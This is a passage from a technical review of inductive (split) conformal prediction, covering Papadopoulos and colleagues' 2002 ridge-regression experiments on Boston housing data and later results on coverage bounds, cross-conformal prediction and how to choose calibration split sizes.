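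They combined ridge regression with polynomial, radial basis function (RBF) and ANOVA spline kernels. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two examples, and it allows ridge regression to fit curves. With each kernel they tried both the absolute residual and the score that scales the residual by a predicted error size. The table gives coverage (the share of true prices inside the intervals) and median interval width in thousands of dollars at the 90, 95 and 99 per cent confidence levels.

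| Kernel | Score | Coverage (%) | Median width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | Absolute | 93.6 / 97.4 / 99.3 | 9.6 / 12.6 / 16.1 |
| RBF | Absolute | 97.5 / 98.6 / 99.6 | 9.9 / 13.5 / 29.4 |
| ANOVA | Absolute | 97.7 / 97.2 / 98.8 | 9.5 / 12.2 / 15.4 |
| Polynomial | Scaled | 95.2 / 97.8 / 99.1 | 9.5 / 11.8 / 15.6 |
| RBF | Scaled | 97.3 / 98.8 / 99.6 | 10 / 12.7 / 23.5 |
| ANOVA | Scaled | 95 / 97.6 / 99.2 | 9.7 / 11.7 / 15 |

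Scaling helped most at the 99 per cent level, especially with the RBF kernel, where it reduced the median width by a fifth. At the 90 per cent level it made little difference.

Papadopoulos and colleagues took the coverage figures as confirmation of validity. Chance can easily explain why one figure, 98.8 per cent, is slightly below the 99 per cent requested, but the high figures are harder to explain. With 99 calibration examples, no tied scores and random splits, a 90 per cent interval misses with probability exactly 10 per cent, by the proof of Proposition 1, so average coverage should be close to 90 per cent. With the absolute residual it was between 93.6 and 97.7 per cent. The standard deviation of the average over 100 independent splits with 25 test examples each is only about 0.7 percentage points, so even 93.6 per cent is more than five standard deviations too high.

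Another anomaly in the ANOVA figures for the absolute residual is that coverage falls from 97.7 per cent at the 90 per cent level to 97.2 per cent at the 95 per cent level. This is impossible on the same splits, because each 95 per cent interval contains the corresponding 90 per cent interval. A misprint or the use of different splits for each level could explain the fall, but different splits would not explain the excess coverage. The paper explains neither anomaly.

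The method itself is unlikely to be the cause. Papadopoulos and colleagues used the Boston data again in their nearest-neighbour experiments, with 99 calibration examples and the absolute residual as the nonconformity measure. Their intervals missed 9.47, 4.88 and 0.79 per cent of the prices at the three confidence levels, about the rates expected from the proof.

### Interval widths compared with the TCM

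The 2002 regression paper also compared the ICM with the ridge regression TCM of Nouretdinov and colleagues, using the polynomial kernel. These are the median widths on the Boston data:

| Confidence level | ICM, scaled score | TCM | ICM compared with TCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.5 | 7.5 | 27% wider |
| 95% | 11.8 | 9.3 | 27% wider |
| 99% | 15.6 | 18.8 | 17% narrower |

Papadopoulos and colleagues called the difference "small". The 2,000 dollars is only about 4 per cent of the price range from the cheapest to the most expensive area, but an interval 27 per cent wider is a substantial loss of efficiency. The comparison also favours the ICM, which used the scaled score. With the absolute residual, the kind of score the TCM used, the ICM's intervals were 28 per cent wider at the 90 per cent level and 35 per cent wider at the 95 per cent level.

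The unexplained coverage makes it hard to say how much of this loss came from splitting the data. If the ICM's 90 per cent intervals really covered 95 per cent of the prices, they were wider than necessary, and correctly calibrated intervals would have been closer in width to the TCM's. The ICM's intervals were narrower than those of an older TCM for regression, from 1999, with mean widths of 10.8, 12.7 and 17.5 at the three levels, against 12.4, 16.7 and 28.8.

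The later nearest-neighbour experiments allow a more direct comparison, because both methods used the same underlying algorithm, score and test sets. With the absolute residual, the ICM's median intervals on the Boston data were 13, 9 and 17 per cent wider than the TCM's at the three levels. On five larger data sets, with between 4,177 and 8,192 examples, they were at most 6 per cent wider. Papadopoulos and colleagues attributed the difference to the smaller number of scores available to the ICM, which had 99 calibration examples on the Boston data and 299 or 399 on the others.

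The ICM could also use scores that the TCM could not. One divides the residual by a quantity that grows as the labels of the nearest neighbours disagree more. In a TCM those labels can include the candidate label, which breaks the straight-line relationship that the shortcut requires. On simulated data about bank queues, this score gave the ICM a median interval width of 0.084 at the 90 per cent level, compared with 0.121 for the best TCM.

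In the 2002 paper, Papadopoulos and colleagues briefly tested the method on two larger data sets, each with 8,192 examples, half for training and half for testing. One came from a simulation of bank queues, where the task was to predict the share of customers who leave because every queue is full. The other recorded the activity of a university computer, where the task was to predict the percentage of time its processors spent running users' programs. With the scaled score, the median width of the 99 per cent intervals was 57 per cent of the range of labels for the bank data and 16 per cent for the computer data. Scaling the residuals narrowed the bank intervals by about a fifth.

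They included these sets to show that the ICM could handle large amounts of data, but they reported only the widths of the intervals, not coverage or running times. The paper's claim of a massive gain in speed therefore rested on the argument that the ICM trains only once.

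## What later work found about the guarantee and the cost of splitting

### From "inductive" to "split"

In *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), Lei, G'Sell and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University praised the inductive confidence machine (ICM) as simple, fast and powerful, but wrote that it "seems to have been overlooked". They called it split conformal prediction, after the random split of the data, and credited Papadopoulos and colleagues with similar ideas under the older name. They wanted prediction intervals for methods such as the lasso, a linear regression that can select from more attributes than there are examples, but the full method was too slow for that.

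Later authors have mostly used the name "split conformal prediction" and credited the 2002 work. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) credits Papadopoulos and colleagues with introducing the method. Vovk (2012) cited both 2002 papers, on regression and classification, in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. The Royal Holloway group also adopted the word "split" in *Computationally efficient versions of conformal predictive distributions* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2019), which extended the method to predict whole probability distributions.

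The method was once neglected, but Vovk (2025), in *Inductive randomness predictors*, called it the most popular kind of conformal prediction. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes it as widely used. Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, list applications in medical diagnosis, finance, robotics and language models.

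### An upper limit on coverage

Proposition 1 of the 2002 regression paper guarantees coverage of at least 1 − δ. Lei and colleagues later showed that coverage is also at most 1 − δ + 1/(k + 1) if no two scores are equal.

This follows from the earlier proof. Without ties, the region misses the true value with probability exactly j/(k + 1), where j is δ(k + 1) rounded down. Rounding down removes less than 1, so coverage exceeds the target of 1 − δ by less than 1/(k + 1). The excess can be almost 10 percentage points with nine calibration examples, but it is below 1 point with 99 and below 0.1 points with 999.

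Tied scores remove the upper limit on coverage. Papadopoulos gave the extreme case of a score that equals 1 for every example. Every p-value is then 1, so the region always contains every label.

### Coverage with one calibration set

Both limits apply to coverage averaged over many calibration sets. For any one set, coverage on future examples may be higher or lower than 1 − δ.

When the examples are independent and no scores tie, the exact distribution of coverage is known. Each calibration score has a percentile among all the scores that the trained rule could produce, and these k percentiles are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The region contains the true label when the new score is no larger than the j-th largest calibration score, so coverage equals the percentile of that calibration score. This percentile is the j-th largest of the k, so it has a Beta(k + 1 − j, j) distribution,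 whose mean is 1 − j/(k + 1).

Marques F. (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derived the same distribution from exchangeability alone by adding new examples one at a time. For the nine houses and a 20 per cent error rate, the first new price falls inside its interval with probability 8/10. If it does, the probability for the second rises to 9/11, because the calibration residuals were probably large. If it does not, the probability falls to 8/11.

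The Beta distribution explains a result in Papadopoulos's 2008 tests that might otherwise look like a failure. He used 999 calibration examples and 14,500 test examples from the Shuttle data. At the 95 per cent confidence level, j is 50 and coverage follows Beta(950, 50), with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. The table compares the expected error rates with those he obtained using the difference between network outputs as the score.

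| Confidence level | Expected errors | Standard deviation between calibration sets | Errors on Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.3 points | 0.77% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.7 points | 6.48% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.9 points | 10.92% |

The rate of 6.48 per cent means about 940 errors in 14,500 regions, instead of the expected 725. If the errors were independent, the excess would be eight standard deviations, too large to explain by chance. But all the regions depend on the same calibration scores, and under the Beta distribution the excess is only about two standard deviations. Roughly one calibration set in forty would give a rate that high.

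Vovk turned this variation into a two-parameter PAC guarantee. For independent examples, the error rate of the calibrated rule exceeds δ + √(ln(1/η)/(2k)) with probability at most η. With k = 999, δ = 5 per cent and η = 5 per cent, this limit is 8.9 per cent. His more exact version, based on the binomial distribution, lowers it to about 6.2 per cent. A user who wants to be 95 per cent sure that the error rate is no higher than 5 per cent can therefore run the ICM at a significance level of 3.9 per cent. Unlike the PAC bound of 1.7 for the postal digits, these limits are useful in practice because they depend on the number of calibration examples, not on the complexity of the trained rule.

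Marques F. calculated that 1,806 calibration examples are enough to give a 95 per cent probability that long-run coverage is within 1 percentage point of 95 per cent. Narrowing the margin to half a point takes 7,278 examples, about four times as many.

### Groups, individual inputs and changing data

A correct average error rate can hide differences between kinds of input. Vovk gave the example of a predictor with an overall error rate of 5 per cent that errs for 10 per cent of men and no women.

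When there are only a few known groups, a simple remedy is to compare each new example only with calibration examples from its own group. Proposition 1 then applies to each group separately. The groups can also be defined by the label. In spam filtering, for instance, the user can set a lower error rate for genuine emails than for spam, because losing a genuine email does more harm. However, every group needs enough calibration examples of its own.

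A useful coverage guarantee for every individual input needs further assumptions or has to be approximate. Vovk adapted a result by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman about attributes that vary continuously, so that no exact combination has a positive probability. If a regression method guaranteed coverage of 1 − δ for each combination, whatever the distribution, its regions would be infinitely long with probability at least 1 − δ. In classification, the region would include each class with at least that probability, however implausible the class was. The training set will almost certainly contain no example with exactly the same attributes as a new input, so the data cannot rule out that labels are distributed quite differently there.

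The guarantee can also fail when new data differ from the calibration data. Suppose every house price rises by 10,000 dollars after calibration. The calibration residuals don't change, so the interval for a prediction of 22.0 is still 18.9 to 25.1, and it now misses almost every house that receives that prediction. A larger calibration set from before the price rise would not help.

### Two costs of splitting

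The ICM gains speed but loses efficiency. Papadopoulos attributed the loss to the underlying algorithm having fewer examples to learn from and the p-values being based on fewer scores. He judged the total loss negligible, but the accuracy of his networks reflects only the effect of having fewer training examples.

Vovk (2012), in *Cross-conformal predictors*, found that too few training examples produce a poor rule and confidence that is too low on average, while too few calibration examples make confidence vary a great deal from one random split to the next. In regression, too few training examples make the intervals wider, and too few calibration examples make their widths less stable.

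Papadopoulos held back less than a tenth of the training data for calibration, Vovk held back a third, and Lei and colleagues held back half. Lei and colleagues chose equal halves for simplicity and noted that a complex regression method might need more than half of the data for training.

They also considered making several random splits and keeping only the labels that appear in every region. With N splits, each region must use a significance level of δ/N to preserve the guarantee, and this makes each region larger. They proved that in large samples, under fairly general conditions, this enlargement outweighs the reduction from keeping only the shared labels, and they recommended a single split.

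### Cross-conformal prediction

Vovk proposed cross-conformal prediction, a different way to use all the data. It divides the training set into K parts, usually five or ten, and each part in turn serves as the calibration set for a rule trained on the others. To test a label, the user counts the calibration scores in each part that are at least as large as the new example's score under that part's rule. The p-value is the sum of these counts plus one for the new example, divided by the number of training examples plus one. Every training example contributes a score, and with ten parts each rule learns from 90 per cent of the data.

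Vovk compared the ICM with the five-part method on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails, using boosted decision trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones). He randomly split the emails eight times into 3,600 for training and 1,001 for testing. Mean confidence was 99.21 per cent for the ICM and 99.24 per cent for the five-part method, while the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.109 to 0.050 percentage points. The five-part method's main benefit on these data was therefore stability, but it required training five rules instead of one.

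The method loses the proof of validity because its p-value is approximately the average of K p-values, and an average of valid p-values need not be valid. Suppose the first of two p-values, p, is uniform between 0 and 1. Let the second be 0.10 − p when p is at most 0.10, and equal to p otherwise. The second is then uniform too, so both are valid. But whenever p is at most 0.10, which happens 10 per cent of the time, their average is 0.05. A user who rejects labels at the 5 per cent level would be wrong twice as often as intended.

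Averaging p-values can also make the error rate at most twice the chosen significance level. Vovk (2020), in *Cross-conformal e-prediction*, noted that doubling the average p-value restores validity. He also proposed replacing p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against a label, and its expected value is at most 1 when the label is true. An average of e-values is still an e-value, so this version is always valid.

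Without such changes, the proven coverage of cross-conformal prediction is 1 − 2δ minus a small correction. With five parts and 3,600 training examples, that is just under 90 per cent when the user asks for 95. On Spambase the actual error rates were close to the chosen levels. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) reported in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* that coverage is typically at or above the target. Their jackknife+, a related regression method that leaves out one training example at a time, also has a proven coverage of 1 − 2δ and usually achieves about 1 − δ, but it must train one rule per example. They constructed artificial cases in which the jackknife+'s coverage falls to almost 1 − 2δ, so a better proof could not remove the factor of two.

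### How many examples to hold back

Anyone who keeps to a single split still has to choose its proportions. Das and colleagues worked out in June 2026 how the choice affects the expected length of a regression interval. They assumed that each label is a fixed function of the attributes plus random noise, and that the noise has the same distribution for every input. For symmetric noise, the excess over the ideal length is approximately

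a/m^β + b/k

where a and b are constants. The first term comes from the squared error of the trained rule and shrinks as the proper training set grows. A larger β means that the algorithm learns faster. The second term comes from estimating the threshold with k scores.

Das and colleagues chose the split that makes the two terms shrink at the same rate, so m must grow in proportion to k^(1/β). For linear regression β is 1, so the two sets should grow in proportion. Nadaraya–Watson regression, a nonparametric method that predicts a weighted average of nearby labels, learns more slowly when there are many attributes. With d attributes, m should grow as k^(1 + d/4), or k^2.25 for five attributes. For neural networks they had only an upper limit on the error, which gave m growing roughly as k^3.5 in their five-attribute simulations. For these slower learners, the share of data held back should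 fall as the data set grows.

These results give growth rates, not percentages. For linear regression, a two-to-one split satisfies the theory as well as equal halves do, although roughly equal halves gave the shortest intervals in the simulations. Matching the two terms also does not minimise their sum. When β is below 1, the sum is smallest when k grows as m^((1 + β)/2), which is faster than the m^β of the matched split. The matched split therefore holds back too few examples for very large data sets, although the excess length still shrinks at the best possible rate.

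To obtain a percentage, Das and colleagues proposed a rule based on the data:

1. Divide the data into several small subsets.
2. In each subset, try a range of splits, for example from 40 to 90 per cent for training, and record which gives the shortest intervals.
3. Average the best shares.
4. Use the growth rate to extend the result to the full data set.

In a nonparametric simulation with 300 examples, the best share of the data to use for training was about 75 per cent. The formula raised this to 91 per cent for 2,000 examples, close to the best share they observed at that size. They also tested a neural network on 824 measurements of concrete strength. The best share was 66 per cent on subsets of 206, and the formula raised it to 88 per cent for the full set, again in line with the results there. This test is weaker evidence because they chose the growth rate heuristically.

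The rule saves computing time because the repeated training uses only small subsets. To keep the exact guarantee, however, a user should choose the share using examples that are not later used for calibration, as with the choice of a ridge penalty.

The best split also depends on the error rate. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Efficiency in Conformalized Regression*, studied intervals built from linear estimates of an upper and a lower limit for the label. They proved that the average gap between the actual and ideal lengths is at most of the order

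1/√m + 1/(δ²m) + 1/√k + e^(−δ²k)

The calibration term here is 1/√k rather than 1/k because they counted both intervals that are too short and intervals that are too long, which partly cancel in an expected length. Very small error rates need so much data because of the terms containing δ². When δ is 5 per cent, δ²k reaches 1 at 400 calibration examples, but when δ is 1 per cent, it takes 10,000.

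### A predictor that is never worse

Even with the best split, the ICM's smallest possible p-value is 1/(k + 1). Vovk showed in 2025 that this limit comes partly from assuming only exchangeability. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, then for every ICM whose score is not the same for all examples, there is another predictor that strictly dominates it, with p-values that are never larger and are sometimes smaller.

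In this construction, the user picks a threshold before seeing the calibration scores. The p-value differs from the ICM's only when all k calibration scores fall below the threshold and the new example's score with a candidate label is above it. The label's p-value then drops from 1/(k + 1) to k^k/(k + 1)^(k + 1). For k = 99, this lowers the lowest possible p-value from 0.01 to about 0.0037.

The smaller value is valid whatever the distribution. Let q be the probability that an example with its true label scores above the threshold. If the draws are independent, the probability that 99 examples score below the threshold and the hundredth scores above it is q(1 − q)^99. This is largest when q = 1/100, where it equals 0.01 × 0.99^99, or about 0.0037, so the true label receives the reduced p-value with at most that probability.

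Exchangeability alone would not be enough to reduce the probability from 0.01 to 0.0037. If someone shuffles 100 scores, exactly one of which is above the threshold, that score comes last with probability 0.01. With independent draws, the number of scores above the threshold is random, and the probability that it is exactly one is at most about 37 per cent. Multiplying the two probabilities gives at most about 0.0037.

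With 99 calibration houses and an error rate of 0.5 per cent, the ordinary ICM always returns the whole number line. The modified version instead returns the prediction plus or minus a threshold, provided all the calibration residuals are below that threshold. But the user has to choose the threshold in advance, without knowing what will work. If it is too low, some calibration residual will probably exceed it and the result will still be the whole line. If it is too high, the interval will be too wide to be useful.

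Vovk asked only for further study and did not recommend replacing the ICM. In the published version of *Inductive randomness predictors*, he explained that the predictors that dominate it are more complicated and harder to compute. In the e-value version of the problem, they improve on the ICM by a factor of at most about 2.72, and a gain of that size is rare. In an earlier version of the paper, he had compared the result to a known curiosity in statistics, in which an estimator can be made unusually accurate at one arbitrarily chosen value, and had suggested that "inadmissible", the standard term for a dominated method, was too harsh here.

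Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman had already shown that any replacement for conformal prediction could achieve only limited gains, but theorems of this kind contained unspecified constants, which made them hard to apply to data sets of ordinary size. In *Universality of conformal prediction under the assumption of randomness*, Vovk (2026) proved limits without such constants. These limits apply to gains over the whole class of conformal predictors, including full conformal prediction, so they do not limit the efficiency lost by splitting the data.
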